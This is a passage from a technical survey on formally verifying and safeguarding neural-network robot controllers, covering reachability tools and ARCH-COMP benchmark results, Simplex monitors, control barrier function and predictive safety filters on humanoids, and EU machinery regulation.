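where c is the centre, each g is a fixed vector called a generator, and each α can take any value between −1 and 1. The pendulum's starting box has its centre at (0.15, 0) and the generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.1). A linear step maps the centre and each generator separately, so it introduces no wrapping error. After one step, the generators are about (0.05, −0.026) and (0.005, 0.075). The minus sign preserves the fact that a larger tilt goes with a lower velocity.

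The sine in the pendulum's equation isn't linear, so the calculation needs a bound on the error from replacing it with a straight line. A Taylor model represents a function as a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. Between 0.1 and 0.2 rad, the line that touches the sine curve at 0.15 rad is wrong by at most 0.00025. This error changes the next velocity by at most about 0.0001, which the software can add as one more small generator. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the α's, so the set can be curved as well as slanted.

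The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the set's width. Adding terms to the polynomial usually reduces the error, but for some functions only up to a certain width. For a tanh unit expanded around zero, this limit is about 1.57 on either side, and it shrinks as the unit's response becomes steeper.

Xie and Alanwar avoid the limit by using Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over its whole range instead of around one point. On a simulated oscillator whose damping switches smoothly between two levels, the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev enclosure proved that the oscillator met the requirement. The benefit is usually smaller. With degree-four polynomials, the widest starting set they could certify was at most 1.67 times as wide as with Taylor polynomials.

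An engineer can also split the starting box and follow each piece separately. This reduces every kind of looseness, but it can take a lot of computation. Dividing the pendulum's box into ten parts along each axis gives 100 boxes, each a tenth as wide. If the enclosures still grow by 42% per step, they are back to the original width after six or seven steps, so a hundred times the computation extends the proof by only about a third of a second. Reducing the growth before splitting is usually better.

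*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that can express the bounds on a later state in terms of the starting state, which preserves the dependence across steps, and can split the set at any step. On two test problems, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume than splitting only at the start, with 96 pieces in each case. CLIPPER still outputs its results as axis-aligned boxes. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that this is why it was slower than a zonotope tool on vehicles that turn, where the set of states rotates.

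### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, runs such tools on the same computer and the same problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant and a separate method for the network. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof on some of the benchmarks.

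| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227, smaller starting set | Unknown | No result |
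| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |

The quadrotor has three times as many state variables as the largest system proved to converge in the previous section. But it only has to reach a given height and hold it until five seconds have passed, which is a weaker requirement than convergence. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

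The tools also found real violations. Three of the tools each took less than seven seconds to show that the controller of a simulated airplane with 12 state variables breaks its limits. One bad run is enough to prove a violation, so the tools follow one starting state instead of a large set.

No tool solved the docking problem, in which a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed requirement. That may not be the only cause, because CORA's enclosure grew rapidly over time even though the simulated motions looked stable. JuliaReach, however, proved the requirement for a range of starting speeds half as wide.

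Nobody solved the full cart-pole problem either. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the looseness can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA succeeded with each starting range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The two navigation networks are the same size, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the robust network and 640 for the ordinary one.

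A proof can also depend on how the model treats time. For the single pendulum, three tools held the network's command constant between updates and proved that the rod is within its limits from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. But immrax models the network as responding continuously, and in that model the rod breaks the limits. Akinwande and colleagues also found a violation when they replaced the continuous motion with Euler steps.

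The tools solved essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### From a limited time to an unlimited one

Computing the reachable states for a limited time can prove that behaviour stays bounded forever, provided the reachable set returns inside the starting set. Suppose the pendulum starts anywhere within 0.1 rad and 0.2 rad/s of upright. The tilt can grow to almost 0.12 rad at first, but after ten Euler steps every state is within about 0.07 rad and 0.17 rad/s, inside the starting box. All later steps therefore stay within the set of states already computed for the first ten.

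The union of all the sets along the way is invariant, meaning that a motion that starts inside it never leaves. This argument holds only if the plant and the controller follow the same rules at all times. If a policy has memory, such as its own previous action, the state must include that memory. The enclosure must also be tight enough to fit back inside the starting set. If the calculation puts an axis-aligned box around the set after every step, the boxes keep growing and never fit back inside the starting box, although the pendulum's true set does.

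Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, applied this idea to a simple simulated walker with four state variables. Walking repeats, so they compared the set of states at the start of one step with the set at the start of the next:

1. They enclosed the motion with ellipsoids until every possible state had passed the moment of foot impact.
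2. They found all the states in which the foot could hit the ground.
3. They calculated how the impact changes the velocities, and checked that the results lay inside the starting ellipsoid.

The calculation took 19.6 seconds. The software also calculated how the result depends on the feedback gains, and gains chosen using this information made the invariant set 4.25 times as large. The walker's controller was a planned motion with linear feedback, not a neural network. The proof shows that the walker stays near its gait, but not that it converges to it.

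### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

These methods work forwards from a set of starting states. Backward methods start from failure states and find the states that lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines both approaches and improves on earlier results for plants with neural network controllers.

The best-known backward method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as 0.5 − |x| for a pendulum that must stay within 0.5 rad. The method calculates V(s), the smallest margin that will ever occur from s if the controller chooses the best commands u and an adversary chooses the worst disturbances w. On a grid of states, it starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly applies

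V(s) ← min( ℓ(s), max over u of min over w of V(s_next) )

until the values stop changing. As the time step shrinks, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name. If V(s) is negative, no controller can guarantee safety from s. To test a particular policy, an engineer uses the policy's own command instead of the best one.

For example, with a torque limit of 5, a rod passing through upright at 1.7 rad/s has a margin of 0.5 at that moment, but V is negative because the motor can no longer stop it in time. The method finds such states without assuming that the safe set is a box, ellipsoid or zonotope. Some run-time safety filters use the result.

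The drawback is that, with 100 grid values for each state variable, every additional variable multiplies the work by 100. The pendulum needs 10,000 grid points, a cart-pole needs 100 million, and a quadrotor with 12 state variables needs 10²⁴. Madabushi and colleagues cite a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation from 2022 that took about 36 hours for a walker with four state variables, but caution that this time isn't directly comparable with their own 19.6 seconds.

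### Obstacles on walking robots

Contact with the ground is the obstacle most specific to legged robots. A foot may have landed in some states of a set and still be in the air in others. The software must then track the two cases separately or merge them into a looser set. Even ignoring slipping, a four-legged robot has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. Madabushi and colleagues' walker has only one kind of impact, and their method also needs coordinates in which the impact condition is linear. None of the 2026 ARCH-COMP benchmarks involves contact with the ground.

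Young and Pugeault found that some walking policies also amplify small differences. For these policies, the true reachable set grows too, so even a perfect enclosure would become wide.

A humanoid has roughly 70 state variables, too many for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. Even splitting each variable's range in two would produce about 10²¹ boxes. Network size is less of an obstacle for some robots. The ARCH-COMP controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and the basic walking network in *SHOES* is within that range, with 896 hidden units. But the walking network has 47 inputs, while no ARCH-COMP controller has more than 12.

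*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes direct verification of planners with millions of neurons as intractable. It instead verifies a small controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path, and leaves the planner out of the calculation.

Cameras add another difficulty, because no equation gives the image a robot will see in each state. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained a network to generate the image from the state and replaced the camera in the control loop with it. A wide range of states then produces a wide range of images, which loosens the bounds on the controller's commands.

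On a simulated cart-pole, Geng and colleagues tried to determine which starting states keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. When they split every variable's range equally, 21.88% of the starting set remained undecided after 800 seconds of computing. Splitting the variable that most affected the controller's actions reduced this to 8.18%. The results apply to the control loop with generated images, and they measured the difference between the generated and real camera images only on samples.

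## Safety filters and backup controllers at run time

A robot can run an unverified policy if a simpler component can overrule it in time. The engineer then has to verify only that component. One such component is a safety filter, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines as a mechanism that continuously monitors the robot's state and changes the intended command when it detects a risk.

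### The Simplex arrangement

In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the robot as long as a simple, trusted controller could still recover from the state the robot is about to enter. A monitor checks this condition at every step and switches to the trusted controller before the condition fails. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines.

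The monitor needs to know which states are recoverable. For the pendulum with a torque limit of 5, there is a simple formula. Near upright, x″ = 9.81x + u. Let v be the angular velocity and define

z = x + v/3.13

where 3.13 is the square root of 9.81. Differentiating gives

x′ = 3.13(z − x)

z′ = 3.13z + u/3.13

The first equation means that the tilt always moves towards z, so the rod stays up as long as z stays small. The second shows when the motor can keep z small. At full opposing torque, u = −5, z shrinks only if 3.13z is less than 5/3.13. Recovery therefore requires

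|x + v/3.13| < 0.51

For a rod at rest, this gives a limit of 0.51 rad, slightly below the full pendulum's 0.535 rad because sin x is smaller than x. If the rod is moving outwards at 1 rad/s, the velocity term lowers the limit by 0.32 rad, so the switch must come before about 0.19 rad (11 degrees). The standard PD controller, limited to a torque of 5, recovers from every state that meets this condition and has a tilt below 0.51 rad, so it can serve as the trusted controller.

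A real monitor has to switch earlier, because the policy keeps acting between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 20 milliseconds and the policy pushes the rod outwards at full torque in between. Between two checks, z can grow from 0.45 to 0.51, so 0.45 is the highest value at which switching is still safe. Another 20 milliseconds of delay lowers that limit to 0.39. For a rod moving outwards at 1 rad/s, the switching angle drops from 0.19 rad to 0.13 rad with the 20-millisecond checks, and to 0.07 rad with the added delay.

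Nesti and colleagues tested the arrangement on a real rotary pendulum, which hangs from the end of a horizontal arm turned by a motor. The learned controller was a network with 769 parameters, and the trusted one was a linear law with four gains. They fitted an ellipsoid inside the linear law's region of attraction and defined an index that rises from 0 at the upright equilibrium to 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor switched to the linear law when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching, which can destabilise a loop. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability and the linear law brought it back.

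Their monitor tested the current state, although they point out that a guarantee requires testing the predicted next state. This shortcut never failed in their experiments because the ellipsoid lay well inside the true region.

Prediction mattered much more on a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used two versions of a geometric path-following rule as trusted controllers and injected faults into the main controller. In a simulation that used the same equations as their proof, predicting one control step ahead kept all 4,000 runs within the limit. The table totals their results on the real robot across three path curvatures and three choices of trusted controller.

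| Prediction time | Interventions | Violations of the limit | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor lag and limits on acceleration. A longer prediction made up for this, but the engineers found the right length by trial and error, so the proof doesn't cover that length.

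Jäger and colleagues then let a network trained on human driving steer the robot along an urban route, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. Not counting activations at the start and end of the route, the monitor intervened three times in three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. So few interventions suggest that the network drove well, but they provide little evidence about the monitor, for which the tests with faults were much more demanding.

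### Out-of-distribution monitors

Some monitors check the network's inputs instead of the plant. An out-of-distribution detector measures how much the current observation differs from the training data and switches to the backup controller when the difference is too large. Nesti and colleagues name such detectors as a possible trigger for Simplex but do not test one.

Unfamiliar states and unrecoverable states are different sets. If the pendulum policy trained within 0.3 rad of upright, a rod at rest at 0.45 rad is unfamiliar, but the PD controller can recover it. A rod at 0.25 rad moving outwards at 1.1 rad/s is beyond recovery, yet it may be familiar because reinforcement learning training includes many falls. A detector of unfamiliar states is more useful for catching sensor faults. If the angle reading rises steadily while the velocity reading stays at zero, the detector can flag the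 combination, whereas the recovery formula would use the wrong velocity.

### Control barrier functions

A filter can also change the policy's command just enough to keep the robot safe, without handing over control. It needs a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows a command u only if

ḣ(s, u) ≥ −α h(s)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. This is bounded behaviour, not convergence.

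If u_π is the policy's command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ḣ(s, u) ≥ −α h(s)

When the condition is linear in the command, it has the form a·u ≥ b. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the solution for a single condition of this kind. A command that satisfies it passes unchanged, and any other command becomes

u = u_π + (b − a·u_π) a / ‖a‖²

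For the pendulum, setting h = 0.5 − z and α = 5 gives the condition u ≤ 7.8 − 25.5z. At a tilt of 0.2 rad and an outward velocity of 0.5 rad/s, z is 0.36, so the command may be at most −1.3. The PD controller commands −5 there, which the filter leaves unchanged. If a policy commands +2, pushing the rod outwards, the filter changes this to −1.3. At z = 0.5, the filter requires a command of −4.9 or lower, which the motor can barely deliver. A second, mirror-image condition covers the other side.

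In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) applied such a filter to a walking policy on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. The filter limited joint positions, velocities and torques and prevented collisions between parts of the body. The researchers measured how often the robot broke each limit. The filter ran 400 times a second and took about 0.35 milliseconds per cycle.

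| Limit | Violations per second, policy alone | Violations per second, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 |

Total violations fell by 92%, but almost all of the reduction was in torque violations, which cutting off the torque command would also have prevented. Velocity violations fell by only a quarter, and a second version of the filter raised them to 1.32 per second. The benefit was clearer on a robot arm. Starting from an unusual pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit.

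### Predictive safety filters

A barrier function that respects the motors' limits is hard to find for a complicated robot. A predictive safety filter instead uses a model to look for a way out. At every step, it does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to.
2. From that state, it searches for a backup plan, a sequence of commands that obeys all limits and ends in a region where a trusted controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
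3. If it finds a plan, the robot executes the policy's command and the filter stores the plan.
4. If not, the robot executes the next command of the plan stored earlier.

If the model is exact and the robot starts with a safe plan, it will always have one. For the pendulum, the plan could be one second of PD control that ends in a level set certified with a Lyapunov function.

How well a safety filter works depends on the quality of its predictions. In the simulated tests of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter that simulated the motion ahead allowed no violations, while one that relied on a network's estimate of safety allowed some, though far fewer than policies without a filter.

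Engineers rarely know a suitable final region for a walking robot, so *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that doesn't need one. The filter simulates the next five footsteps and leaves them unchanged if it predicts no collision with an obstacle. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 variations of the footsteps in parallel, over three rounds, and chooses a safer sequence close to the original. In simulation, the robot had fewer collisions with this filter than with either of two filters based on simplified models of the robot. All the runs on the real robot succeeded, but the method has no safety guarantee and assumes that the obstacles' positions are known.

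More computation made this filter less safe. Increasing the number of search rounds from three to six raised the average number of time steps in contact with an obstacle from about 30 to about 50. Each search then took around 600 milliseconds instead of 200 to 260, and the robot had already moved by the time the new plan arrived.

A filter can supervise a person in the same way. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter ran on a real car while a driver tried to race round an oval track. The filter left the driver's commands mostly unchanged on the straights, slowed the car before the turns, and kept it on the track when the driver misjudged a turn.

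### Training with a filter and then removing it

A policy trained without a filter does not learn to avoid interventions, so Yang and colleagues put the filter inside the training simulation. The simulated robot executes the filtered command, and the reward penalises the policy for proposing commands that the filter has to change. They compared versions of this method on a simple simulated task in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The percentages are success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

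| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy that had never had one. Most of the success without a filter came from the penalty. Adding the filter to training improved the result by less than one percentage point, or by about four percentage points when the point's motion was randomly disturbed.

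Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with both and ran it on hardware without the filter, because noisy state estimates and limited computing power make the filter hard to run on a real humanoid. The robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled.

Removing the filter also removes the guarantee that every command satisfies the barrier condition, whatever the policy proposes. The evidence for safety is then a success rate in tests, and no calculation rules out an unsafe command in a state the tests missed. The guarantee was limited even with the filter, because for obstacle avoidance it relies on modeling the humanoid as a point that can change its velocity instantly.

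Other researchers keep the filter at run time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to work with it and avoid triggering it unnecessarily. Yang, Li and Ames (2026), in *PAC-MAN*, trained a humanoid to dodge balls and found that whether to keep the filter depends on what the robot can see. One type of barrier, used only in training, worked best when the policy received the ball's exact position. It did worse with a fixed camera, and recovered when the camera could follow the ball or when a run-time filter received the exact position. On the real G1 robot, they used a simpler barrier in training and did not provide the ball's exact position, and the robot dodged 95% of throws.

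### Wrong models and late measurements

A monitor is only as accurate as its model of the plant. If the pendulum's motor delivers 4 instead of 5, the recovery limit drops from 0.51 to 0.41. A monitor still set to 0.51 would let the policy enter states from which the PD controller cannot recover. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the mass in the official H1 model differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of the total.

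They corrected the model, added a disturbance observer and calculated how much effect the remaining error could have. If the error changes a joint's acceleration by at most δ, and the filter uses the constant λ in place of α, a joint that starts within its velocity limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. With λ = 10 per second, an acceleration error of 2 rad/s² can put the joint at most 0.2 rad/s over its limit. Raising λ reduces this excess but lets the joint approach its limit faster, so the filter has to brake harder. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a filter designed for this kind of model error and tests it on the humanoid TOCABI.

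Wrong measurements affect the monitor just as directly. With angle readings 5 milliseconds apart, a 0.001 rad error in one reading shifts z by 0.064 through the calculated velocity, slightly more than the margin needed for checking every 20 milliseconds. Smoothing the readings adds delay, which also requires a larger margin. A separate controller offers little protection against a biased sensor if the policy, the monitor and the trusted controller all use that sensor.

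### Motor limits and conservatism

Some barrier functions ignore what the motors can do. To keep a joint angle q below q_max, Muraccioli and colleagues require, in the simplest version of their condition,

q″ ≤ −λq′ + (λ²/4)(q_max − q)

For the pendulum with a limit of 0.5 rad and λ = 20, the condition allows any command up to +10 when the rod passes upright at 2 rad/s, so it does not restrict the policy. But the motor cannot stop a rod that passes upright faster than 1.6 rad/s. If the rod is still moving at 2 rad/s when it reaches 0.2 rad, the condition requires a torque of around −12, but the motor can deliver only −5, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

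Muraccioli and colleagues report that, on simulated rough ground, their filter's optimization problem became infeasible at a rate of about 5% in one version and 11% in the other. When this happened, the robot either damped its joints or went back to the policy's command with limited torque. Neither fallback preserves the filter's guarantee, and the choice between them did not significantly affect how long the robot stayed up.

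A more cautious filter avoids such states but interrupts the policy more often. The level set certified for the pendulum with a Lyapunov function reaches only 0.28 rad when the rod is at rest. When the rod is moving outwards at 1 rad/s, a monitor based on this set would switch at 0.08 rad instead of 0.19. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) finds that most barrier functions designed for worst-case disturbances also cover only part of the states that a controller could keep safe. It uses reinforcement learning against an adversary to approximate the full set, and obtains much larger safe sets on a simulated pendulum.

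Jäger and colleagues made the monitor less conservative by combining two trusted controllers. The slower one can recover from larger deviations, and the faster one takes over as the error shrinks. In simulation, the pair let the main controller drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each trusted controller was used alone. But on the real robot, all three violations at a prediction time of half a second occurred with the pair.

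### Robots that cannot simply stop

For many machines the trusted controller can be very simple, because stopping is safe. Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover that slowed down near walls and stopped if it came too close. The rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds when someone threw a cardboard box in front of it. But a humanoid falls over if it cuts its motors mid-step, so its trusted controller has to keep it balanced. Verifying such a controller is as difficult as proving that a whole walking robot is stable, which engineers cannot yet do.

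A filter that enforces joint limits does not ensure that a robot stays upright. In 200 simulated trials with aggressive speed commands, every run of the H1 without a filter ended with a joint or collision violation, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the better version of the filter, the robot never broke a limit, but it fell in every run, after a median of 3.1 seconds.

If a fall is unavoidable, a filter can still influence where the robot lands. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the worst future harm from each command, measured as how far any part of the robot would enter a space reserved for a person. If a safe command exists, a second network changes the policy's command as little as possible. Otherwise, it aims for the least harm. Falling does not count as harm, so the robot may give up its balance to avoid the person.

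In simulated walking, a G1 with this filter stayed out of the reserved space in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.37% without a filter. When the robot was pushed at the start, the rates were 85.45% with the filter and 21.53% without one. A conventional barrier filter that treated the pushed robot as a moving point did almost as well as the learned filter, at 84.52%. The real robot recovered from a light push. After a strong one, it fell away from the reserved space and landed on its legs and torso. The tests on the real robot were demonstrations that did not measure success rates, and the learned filter has no formal guarantee.

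### Safety law

European machinery law applies its strictest assessment rule to learned components that perform a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* states that a third party must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the Regulation does not define this term, so it is unclear whether it covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. On this wording, a learned safety filter is more likely to need such an assessment than a learned walking policy supervised by a conventional safety controller. An amending law of July 2026, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been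 published* (2026), also changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machines. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but that the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI under machinery law. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expected these requirements by 2 August 2028.
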